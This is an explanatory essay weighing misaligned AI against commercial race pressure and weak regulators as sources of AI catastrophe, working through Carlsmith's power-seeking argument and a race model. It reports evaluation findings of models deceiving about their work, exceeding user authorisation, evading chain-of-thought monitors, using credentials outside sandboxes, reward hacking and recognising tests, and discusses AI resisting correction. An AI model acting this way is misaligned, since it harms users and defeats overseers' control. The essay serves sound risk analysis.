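# Comparing the risk from misaligned AI with the risks from commercial incentives and weak state capacity

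## What is being compared

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where serious harm would come from. Some worry most about AI systems, which may act in ways their makers never intended. Others worry about the companies, whose income and standing depend on releasing systems quickly, and still others about governments that lack the staff, information or authority to restrain those companies. The disagreement matters because money and political attention are scarce. Someone who fears the systems will want to put these resources into technical research, while someone who fears the companies may prefer liability law.

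Suppose a firm builds an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with access to other software, and sells it to electricity companies to schedule their repairs. During testing, engineers notice that the agent sometimes mutes a safety alarm because this lets it finish the schedule sooner. They ask for two more months, but a rival has just announced a similar product, and the managers release the agent that week. The law requires a public office to inspect such systems, but the office has four engineers and no right to see the firm's test results, so nobody inspects the agent. In the sixth week, the agent mutes an important alarm and a substation burns. A region loses power for several days in winter, and people die.

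An engineer could blame the fire in this story on the agent's habit of muting alarms, an economist on the release date, and a civil servant on the understaffed office. Each has a point, because the fire would not have happened if any of the three had been missing. But if the inquiry afterwards had the money to address only one, it would have to decide which of them to fix.

### The three causes

A misaligned AI system acts on aims or habits that its developers and users did not intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines an aligned system, in a narrow technical sense, as one that tries to carry out the wishes of the people who design or use it. The sense is narrow because it leaves open whether those wishes are good, so a system that faithfully served a dictator would count as aligned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*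 (2026) defines alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. That emphasis lets us call the alarm-muting agent misaligned without first settling whether a machine really has goals.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes two forms of misalignment. In specification gaming, a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose, as the repair agent did. In a treacherous turn, a system appears aligned during training and reveals other priorities after release, once it is capable enough to act on them. Misalignment is different from incompetence. If the agent had burned the substation because it misread a gauge, it would have been unreliable rather than misaligned, and the remedy would have been a better agent of the same kind.

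Commercial incentives are the rewards and pressures (revenue, investment, rivals) that lead a firm to take risks whose harm falls on others. Economists call such harm an externality. In the story, the firm collects the income from an early release, while the people without heating bear most of the damage. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern when they surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The panel judged users and the general public most vulnerable to harm from AI, and put most of the responsibility for preventing it on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments.

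Competition strengthens the incentive. A developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the commercial loss from the delay, while the benefit goes to society at large, so even a conscientious manager has a reason to hurry. When each developer cuts precautions for fear that another will get there first, the result is called race dynamics. Saeri and colleagues use a similar term, "competitive dynamics", which covers states racing for strategic advantage as well as commercial incentives.

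State capacity is a government's ability to find out what is happening, decide what to do, and enforce its decisions. It differs from willingness to act, since a government may be able to regulate AI but prefer not to. People who complain that governments are failing on AI often conflate three conditions that call for different remedies.

Weak state capacity can mean an absence of rules. Some governments have passed laws on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024; a South Korean law on "high-impact" AI in critical sectors; and California's SB 53, which covers safety frameworks and incident reporting. It also lists non-binding advice, such as a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Where rules are missing, the remedy is legislation,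 and the obstacle may be a lack of political will.

Regulatory capture is a different problem. The rules exist, and the regulator may have plenty of staff, but it has come to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. A bigger budget would do little to fix this. If the head of the inspection office had approved the repair agent in the hope of a job at the firm, having forty engineers instead of four would not have helped.

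A government may also have rules and honest officials but lack the staff, money or access to apply them. This is weak state capacity in the strict sense, and it is the condition in the story. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that when a country tries to change the pressures on firms through regulation and liability, the biggest obstacle tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a lack of access too, finding that policymakers have limited information about how developers test and monitor their systems. In practice, the conditions make one another worse. Legislators who cannot find out what developers are doing write poor laws or none, and a regulator without its own experts will tend to rely on the industry's.

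### Misuse, accident and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most analysts divided the risks from AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, as when a criminal fakes a voice to commit fraud. Accidents meant harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that these categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed a third perspective, which they called structural, on how technology shapes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation shapes the technology.

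They illustrated the idea with the outbreak of the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and all at once, or not at all. Historians still debate how much this mattered. But if the interpretation is right, the railways did great harm while running as their builders intended and without anyone misusing them.

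The misuse, accident and structural perspectives differ most in the changes they lead people to consider. Someone thinking about misuse asks how to change a malicious person's motives or access, and someone thinking about accidents asks how to make an engineer more careful or competent. Someone taking the structural view suspects that in many situations neither change would reduce the risk much, because another person under the same pressure would do the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

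They also gave a real example similar to the imagined one. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its brittle vision system. By their account, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineering might have helped, but the car had detected the victim in time without it.

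In this scheme, misaligned AI belongs roughly under accident, though that label is disputed. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one side argued that a disaster caused by negligence is not an accident. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural", rather than "accident", suggested that nobody in particular had done wrong. Commercial incentives and weak state capacity both belong under structure, so the scheme separates misalignment from the other two causes but gives no basis for choosing between those two.

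Misuse often comes up alongside the three sources of risk compared here, though it is not one of them. Hasty firms and weak governments both make misuse easier, and success with alignment may make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a person who wants to use an advanced AI system to seize power needs one that reliably follows instructions.

### Hazards and risk factors

Arguments about AI risk usually take the form of a threat model, which describes the steps by which a particular cause leads to a particular harm. For the repair agent, the steps might be that the developers reward finished schedules, the agent learns to mute alarms, the firm releases it, a real alarm goes unheard, and the substation burns. Spelling out the steps lets a critic attack the weakest one and lets an engineer look for the easiest one to prevent. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power do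 similar work when they identify hazards and hazardous events, assess and control the risk of each, and decide how much risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies this method to AI and treats deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its makers' aims, as one such hazardous event.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, like a virus or a leaking gas pipe. A risk factor is a condition that makes other harms more likely or worse. The philosopher Toby Ord took the idea of a risk factor from public health and brought it into the study of human extinction in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Researchers who measure the world's ill health divide it by disease, such as cancer or heart attacks. They also ask how much ill health, across all diseases, would disappear if nobody smoked.

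Ord asked how much existential risk would fall if war between great powers were eliminated for a century. He guessed that it might fall by as much as a tenth, and since he put the total at about one in six, the reduction could be as large as 1.7 percentage points. He was estimating the counterfactual reduction, *R* − *R*′, where *R* is the total risk and *R*′ is the risk that remains when one cause is removed and everything else stays the same. Much of its appeal for Ord was that it applies to both hazards and risk factors.

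Most writers describe misalignment as a hazard, and commercial incentives and weak state capacity as risk factors. Grey and Segerie, for example, make misalignment one of three main categories of risk, together with misuse and with systemic risks, which emerge as AI spreads through society. They call race dynamics, corporate indifference and failures of coordination "risk amplifiers", which make every category more likely and more severe. The first obstacle to ranking misaligned AI against commercial pressure is that the same harm can be attributed to both. Similarly, many deaths from lung cancer are also deaths from smoking, and a list of deaths by disease would leave out smoking altogether.

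The distinction is also less firm than it looks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the pathways to harm from the weak safeguards that let dangerous activity proceed, but counts competitive deployment as a pathway. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents the institute's AI Risk Repository as a single list of risks that includes "competitive dynamics", "governance failure" and AI pursuing its own goals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys such classifications and calls the choice of categories "fairly subjective".

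Economic pressure can do harm by itself, not only by making faulty AI systems more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention monopolies, the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy, all of which could follow from AI that works as designed. So the usual description of commercial incentives as only a risk factor slightly favours the view that misalignment should come first.

### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

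A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, or comparable damage to society, but studies use very different thresholds. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues required more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They note that an earlier forecasting study had required 800 million deaths. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, which is also roughly 800 million people, though affecting people is a looser test than killing them. A long enough blackout could therefore count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study because of its financial cost alone, without coming near the other two thresholds. Comparing probabilities of "catastrophe" from different studies means little without checking what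 each study counted.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The forum essay *What is existential security* quotes Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia from which nobody can escape, even if the dystopia killed few people or took decades to arrive. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt, because the loss must be permanent.

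### Three positions

Those who give priority to the risk from misaligned AI think a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could take control away from people, who might then be unable to correct the mistake. The most common reason for expecting a system to try this is that power helps with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung credit that argument mainly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and cite Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo among those who have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe in this way.

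People who see commercial incentives as the main risk argue that firms will keep releasing unsafe systems, however much their engineers know about safety, as long as rushing is profitable and other people suffer the harm. Saeri and colleagues argue similarly that, without outside constraints, the developers most responsible for preventing harm have structural reasons not to act.

People who consider weak state capacity the main risk argue that every dangerous industry has faulty products and impatient firms, and that the harm becomes catastrophic where no government can police them. One member of the Delphi panel took a similar view, assigning less responsibility to companies than to governments and regulators, whose job it ultimately is to protect the public. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blame both commercial incentives and weak state capacity. They attributed the Uber crash to pressure on the company's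 engineers, and named the weakness of regulators as the main obstacle to relieving that pressure.

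## The case for putting misaligned AI first

People who put misaligned AI first start from the possibility that a system will resist being fixed. In the story of the repair agent, the engineers could have stopped the alarm-muting by rewriting the software, and the agent would not have resisted. A more capable system might foresee that a rewrite would make it finish fewer schedules and try to prevent the change. Its makers would then have to overcome that resistance as well as fix the fault.

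### Why a capable system might resist correction

Carlsmith (2021) set out this argument step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He focused on what he called APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems, which have all three of the following properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They plan using a model of the world accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people.

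A misaligned AI can become dangerous without being hostile. Power helps with almost any goal, so even a slightly wrong objective gives the AI a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts this reasoning but treats it as conditional, because whether extra resources would help depends on the system and the limits around it. A capable AI therefore will not necessarily seek power or resist intervention.

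Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Similarly, a factory leak that poisons a river does not move elsewhere once inspectors find it. The factory's owners can also resist correction, by hiding the leak or lobbying against the inspectors. But Carlsmith notes that large corporations, though they can do many things no individual can, still depend on human abilities and, in important ways, follow human values. Their employees can testify against them. A system much more capable than its overseers might have no such weakness. Carlsmith lists lobbying and regulatory capture among the ways it could gain influence, so it could weaken the agencies meant to restrain it.

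The last part of the argument is that losing control to AI, unlike most wars, could be permanent. Someone might therefore put misalignment first even if they think it will probably not end in disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AI that surpasses human intelligence. Two of them, losing to the rival and starting a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is that both countries lose control to the systems they have built.

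Carlsmith did not think an AI system could easily take power. A system that outperforms the best individual human might still lose to a large group of people with good technology, including AI systems that work as intended. New weapons and chips require laboratories and factories, which cost money and attract notice. He also thought it plausible that people would contain some serious failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. Critics who regard AI as a normal technology expect this kind of correction to keep working.

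He gave several reasons why it might not. Capabilities could rise so quickly that people have little time to learn from small failures, particularly if AI systems do much of the research. Safe methods could cost more or produce weaker systems, which researchers call an alignment tax, and careful developers would then fall behind careless ones. A treacherous turn might also come years after a system's release, if open defiance was not worth the risk of detection before then.

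### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith estimated the danger by dividing the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. He gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
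| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
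| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all the premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to above 10%.

He was most uncertain about how hard it would be to build a safe system (premise 3). Developers choose systems whose measured behaviour looks good, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals, and he expected this to make full alignment very difficult. But a developer may not need full alignment, only a system that behaves acceptably in the situations it actually meets. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve this.

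The fourth premise sets a high threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than that of the Chernobyl disaster. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that people would avoid damage on this scale, mainly because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings. He thought humanity was more likely than not to keep control even after a trillion-dollar failure, so he gave the fifth premise a probability of only 40%.

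Expectations about the first premise have shifted since he wrote. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and report that many people now expect this within a decade. Even if the first premise were certain, the probabilities of the other five would multiply to only 7.9%. Faster progress makes the argument more urgent, but most of the disagreement is about whether alignment is hard and whether people would respond in time.

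### The commercial pressure inside the argument

Two of the six premises are partly about the market. The second premise concerns the incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith gives the example that if people want tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer tables that don't burn. Similarly, demand for systems that can plan is enough to create an incentive to build power-seeking AI systems, even if nobody wants them to seek power.

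The third premise requires that unsafe systems look attractive to deploy. A firm might misjudge a system because it performs so profitably in demonstrations. It might also deploy a system it knows is dangerous, and Carlsmith lists externalities and "dysfunctional competitive dynamics" among the causes. His reasons for the fourth premise also include competitive pressure, since he expects the least responsible developers to go first and the others to feel pressure to follow.

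So his 5% reflects both misalignment and commercial pressure. A law that removed all the pressure on firms might, to use invented figures, lower the second premise from 80% to 60% and the third from 40% to 30%. The total would then fall to 2.9% without any new technical knowledge about alignment. Someone who worries mainly about firms could fairly attribute that 2.2-percentage-point drop to commercial pressure.

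A defender of the misalignment view can answer that firms are not the only ones building AI. Governments compete for military advantage, and Carlsmith mentions that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Removing the profit motive would leave these developers with the same technical problem. A reliable alignment method that added little expense or effort would make the third premise false for all of them, so the argument for catastrophe would fail at that step. This seems the best reason for putting misalignment first. It holds only if the method is easy and inexpensive enough for careless developers to use, and it applies only to catastrophes caused by misalignment, since firms in a hurry can do plenty of harm with systems that follow instructions.

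### Evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic

Nobody has observed an AI system taking power from humanity, so the evidence consists of smaller, earlier signs. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it breaks restrictions, misleads users or behaves differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of all three kinds and outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems.

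In September 2026, such tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this could be unsafe.

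The model was also better at complex work than its predecessor and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If she is right, the persistence that makes an agent useful is closely related to its tendency to overstep, so the problem may not go away as the product improves. Neither account gives failure rates, so it is unclear how much worse the model was.

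OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes a plan to look for the cause of the deception and to reward the right behaviour in further training. Less than two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it had by then paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it with their internet access cut off.

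The replacement was not clearly better aligned than GPT-6 Astra, the last version OpenAI had released. According to OpenAI's summary of the tests, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Although the scores stayed roughly level, Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

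Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The company had previously rated the risk "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, some of which had ended in intrusions into real organisations. It also gave a "low" rating to Claude Opus 5.5, which it released later in September.

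Anthropic explains the rating in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment across many situations, if it existed, would very probably have been discovered. It acknowledges that it could be wrong, since dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow, and models might recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic is also rating its own products. The rating covers current systems, so someone could accept it and still share Carlsmith's fear of more capable ones.

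The behaviour Anthropic measures has also become much rarer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which the company placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment). Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39% of them and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November with another "low" rating, in 3.1%. The later Mythos models were more capable than the earlier ones but broke the rules less often in this test.

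AI may also help fix failures in AI systems. An August 2026 study of automated researchers, AI agents that carry out safety research, found that they mitigated all ten failures they targeted. If such work scales, alignment could turn out to be easier than Carlsmith feared. But his argument is mostly about failures that nobody has noticed yet, and the study covered only known ones.

### When the model recognises the test

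All these results are harder to interpret if a model can detect when it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test would still look good in the laboratory. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over a single training run.

Newer models show the same tendency. Among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the ones that most often voiced a suspicion of being in a test. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their conduct in real use harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% may therefore reflect models getting better at recognising tests. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since Anthropic had trained specifically against the behaviour being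 tested, but its share of the fall can't be determined from the rates alone.

### What the view predicts

If misalignment is the main source of danger, we should expect AI systems to behave in unintended ways even at careful firms and under good regulators, and this behavior should become more serious as systems become more capable. If haste is the main source, we should expect the bad behavior mostly at the firms that take the least care.

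There is now some independent evidence on careful firms. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, that cover reward hacking (also called specification gaming). Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

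The conduct persists in even the best models, which fits the misalignment view. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that a developer's choices make a great difference, which is closer to what someone worried about incentives would expect. The comparison is rough, because twenty-five scenarios are few and a firm's ranking changes with the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, came first on resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

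The prediction about capability is harder to judge, because failures can become more serious even as they become less frequent. GPT-6.1 Astra fits the prediction, since it was more capable and worse at keeping within limits. The Claude models became more capable but broke the rules less often. Yet a rare failure can do more damage if the agent has access to a power grid than if it can only edit a spreadsheet, and none of these tests measures the possible damage. The prediction about good regulators has hardly been tested, because few developers have yet worked under strict, well-staffed supervision.

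### The trouble with multiplying

Many readers distrust a conclusion that comes from multiplying six guesses, and Carlsmith lists several ways the method can mislead. People struggle to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. They are also reluctant to call anything almost certain, so each added premise tends to lower the product. Catastrophe could also come by a route that skips one of the premises. These errors would mostly make the 5% estimate too low.

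A sceptic might say that a story in which six separate things must go wrong is too specific to believe. Carlsmith shared some of this doubt. He wrote that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out wrong, and that he had mostly discussed the subject with people who already worried about it.

His main reply was to repeat the estimate in other forms. Using three premises instead of six, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, he again got about 5%. He did not think this proved much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. But he pointed out that guessing the overall probability directly also has a fault, because it can hide how many things have to happen.

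The reply deals with the number of premises better than with the uncertainty in each. Rating each of the first five premises ten percentage points higher than Carlsmith did raises the product to 12%, and rating each ten points lower reduces it to 1.8%. Small differences of opinion about events decades away therefore change the answer more than sixfold. His own low and high estimates gave results from about 0.1% to 40%. The 5% figure is too unstable on its own to justify ranking misalignment above another danger, though it helps people find the premise on which they disagree.

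*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly warns that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the rest. The laboratory results bear on the third premise, about how hard it is to build a system that behaves as intended, and slightly on the fourth. They provide almost no information about the fifth, because a sandbox test cannot show whether governments and firms would regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster.

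### Conduct without a settled aim

Another objection is that the tests do not show an AI system pursuing aims of its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, an evaluation that gives agents routine tasks and leaves something useful just outside the sandbox. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or gained or tried to gain access, 21 to 32% of the time, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

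These agents behaved as if they were eager to do their job and hadn't been told what was off limits. An agent determined to escape would be unlikely to stop just because someone had explained the rules. GPT-6.1 Astra similarly seems to have overstepped to finish the user's task. If this is the usual pattern, clearer instructions and better training might remove most of the problem.

The case for putting misaligned AI first depends on the systems having some tendency to seek power. Misalignment includes habits as well as aims, and a bad habit is enough for a system to burn down a substation. But Carlsmith himself says that systems that do not seek power do harm within the limits of the power they already have, and will not fight the people who come to repair them. That makes them much more like the polluting factory.

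A better answer is that the argument doesn't require AI agents to have a settled wish for power. An agent that takes a password to finish an errand is a very small example of the mechanism Carlsmith describes, in which extra access is useful for an ordinary goal. If developers give such agents longer and more ambitious tasks, more kinds of access will be useful, and human interference will become a bigger obstacle. How far this goes depends on how far ahead the systems plan, and Carlsmith counted short planning horizons among the reasons large-scale damage might never happen.

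Some defenders go further and suggest that a system with a hidden aim would also obey clearly stated rules, since its developers would retrain it if it disobeyed. The Siren results cannot rule this out. But an obedient system with no hidden aim would produce the same results, so good behaviour in a test should not count as evidence of a hidden aim. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to study the model's internal workings, which is called interpretability research, or watch the model when it has no reason to suspect a test. Anthropic already does some of this, combining interpretability research with reviews of transcripts from the model's use inside the company.

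## The case for putting commercial incentives first

People who put commercial incentives first don't need to decide whether an AI system has hidden aims. They think a firm will release a system it knows to be faulty if the release is profitable, so learning more about the fault may not change what the firm does. In the story of the repair agent, the engineers already knew about the muted alarms, but their managers released the agent because a rival had announced a similar product.

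### Why a firm buys too little safety

Suppose, with invented figures, that two more months of work would cost the firm $20 million in lost sales and make a fire five percentage points less likely. A fire would do $1 billion of damage, of which the firm would pay $100 million in compensation. On average, the delay would prevent $50 million of damage, well above its $20 million cost, but would save the firm only $5 million. The managers therefore have a financial reason to release the agent at once, even if they have judged the risk correctly.

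This is an externality, and it is familiar from other industries. *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023), a paper in the medical journal *The Lancet*, describes its effect on the sale of tobacco, food and fuel. Because other people bear part of the cost, the product is artificially cheap. Customers buy too much of it, and the industry often earns more than it would if it paid for the damage.

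The textbook remedy is to make the firm pay for all the damage it causes. The delay would then save it $50 million, and the managers would wait. But this remedy gets weaker as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other assets. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts the company's cash at $131 billion. That is about an eighth of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. A disaster large enough to bankrupt a developer would cost it as much as one ten times worse, so it has no additional financial reason to prevent the worse one. If the disaster caused human extinction, no one would be left to bring a claim.

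### A model of the race

Competition would push firms to take risks even if they suffered all the damage they caused. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Bostrom also helped develop the argument that power helps with almost any goal, so the model comes from someone who takes misaligned AI very seriously.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum of μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

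A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity could represent how much it loses by coming second.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same safety level, *s*, each wins half the time. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning rather than losing is worth *s*, so the expected gain is ε*s*. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε, an expected loss of ε/2. Cutting is therefore worthwhile whenever *s* is above one half. Both teams cut until they reach one half, where neither can do better by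 changing its choice alone (a Nash equilibrium). The chance of disaster is then 50%, although both teams would have been better off if they had agreed on complete safety.

In general, safety in this case is *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, safety falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because a team with four rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so its own caution rarely affects the outcome.

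If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins. With enmity at 1, the second team regards losing as no better than a disaster, so it would give up almost all its safety to get ahead. The leader can therefore keep only as much safety as its lead in capability. If the capabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Two random capabilities differ by a third on average, so the overall chance of disaster is 67%, higher than when no team knew any capabilities.

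The table applies the formulas from the model with μ equal to 1.

| | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams lowers the danger in every case, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. But it can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams cut back on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

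These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has no customers or regulators and the teams race only once. In a real market, several firms can sell similar products for years, so coming second is rarely as bad as a disaster. The most important assumption is that every precaution slows a team down. If some safety work improved the product, firms would have a reason to do it even in a close race.

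In the model, a disaster is also as bad for the team that causes it as for anyone else, so the 50% comes from rivalry alone and not from teams ignoring harm to others. Either problem can exist without the other, since a monopolist could still neglect harm to strangers and firms that paid for all their damage could still race. Fixing the incentives requires dealing with both, and making firms liable for harm mainly addresses harm to others.

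### Deaths from ordinary products

The race model could be read as only restating the fear of misaligned AI, because it assumes that a careless team may build something disastrous. The history of ordinary products helps answer this objection because cigarettes have no aims.

Gilmore and colleagues estimate that tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels account for 19 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths worldwide. That is a million deaths, the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe, roughly every three weeks.

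Gilmore and colleagues took the figure from the Global Burden of Disease study for 2019. Such studies estimate how many deaths a risk such as smoking contributes to by comparing actual deaths with the number expected if exposure to the risk were as low as possible. Using the same study, they attribute another 1.2 million deaths to harmful commercial practices. They consider the total too low because it leaves out products such as lead and prescribed opioids, and because some other estimates for the main products are higher. Adding up those estimates, they reach 33 million deaths a year, though this may count a death twice if, for example, both smoking and diet contributed to it.

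The estimate is less helpful for measuring the harm done by commercial incentives. It counts deaths from products but leaves out their benefits, which for fossil fuels include heated homes and working hospitals. People would also still smoke, drink and burn coal if nobody profited from it, so removing the profit motive would prevent fewer than 19 million deaths a year, and nobody knows how many fewer. Still, even a tenth of 19 million deaths would meet the Delphi threshold for a catastrophe every year.

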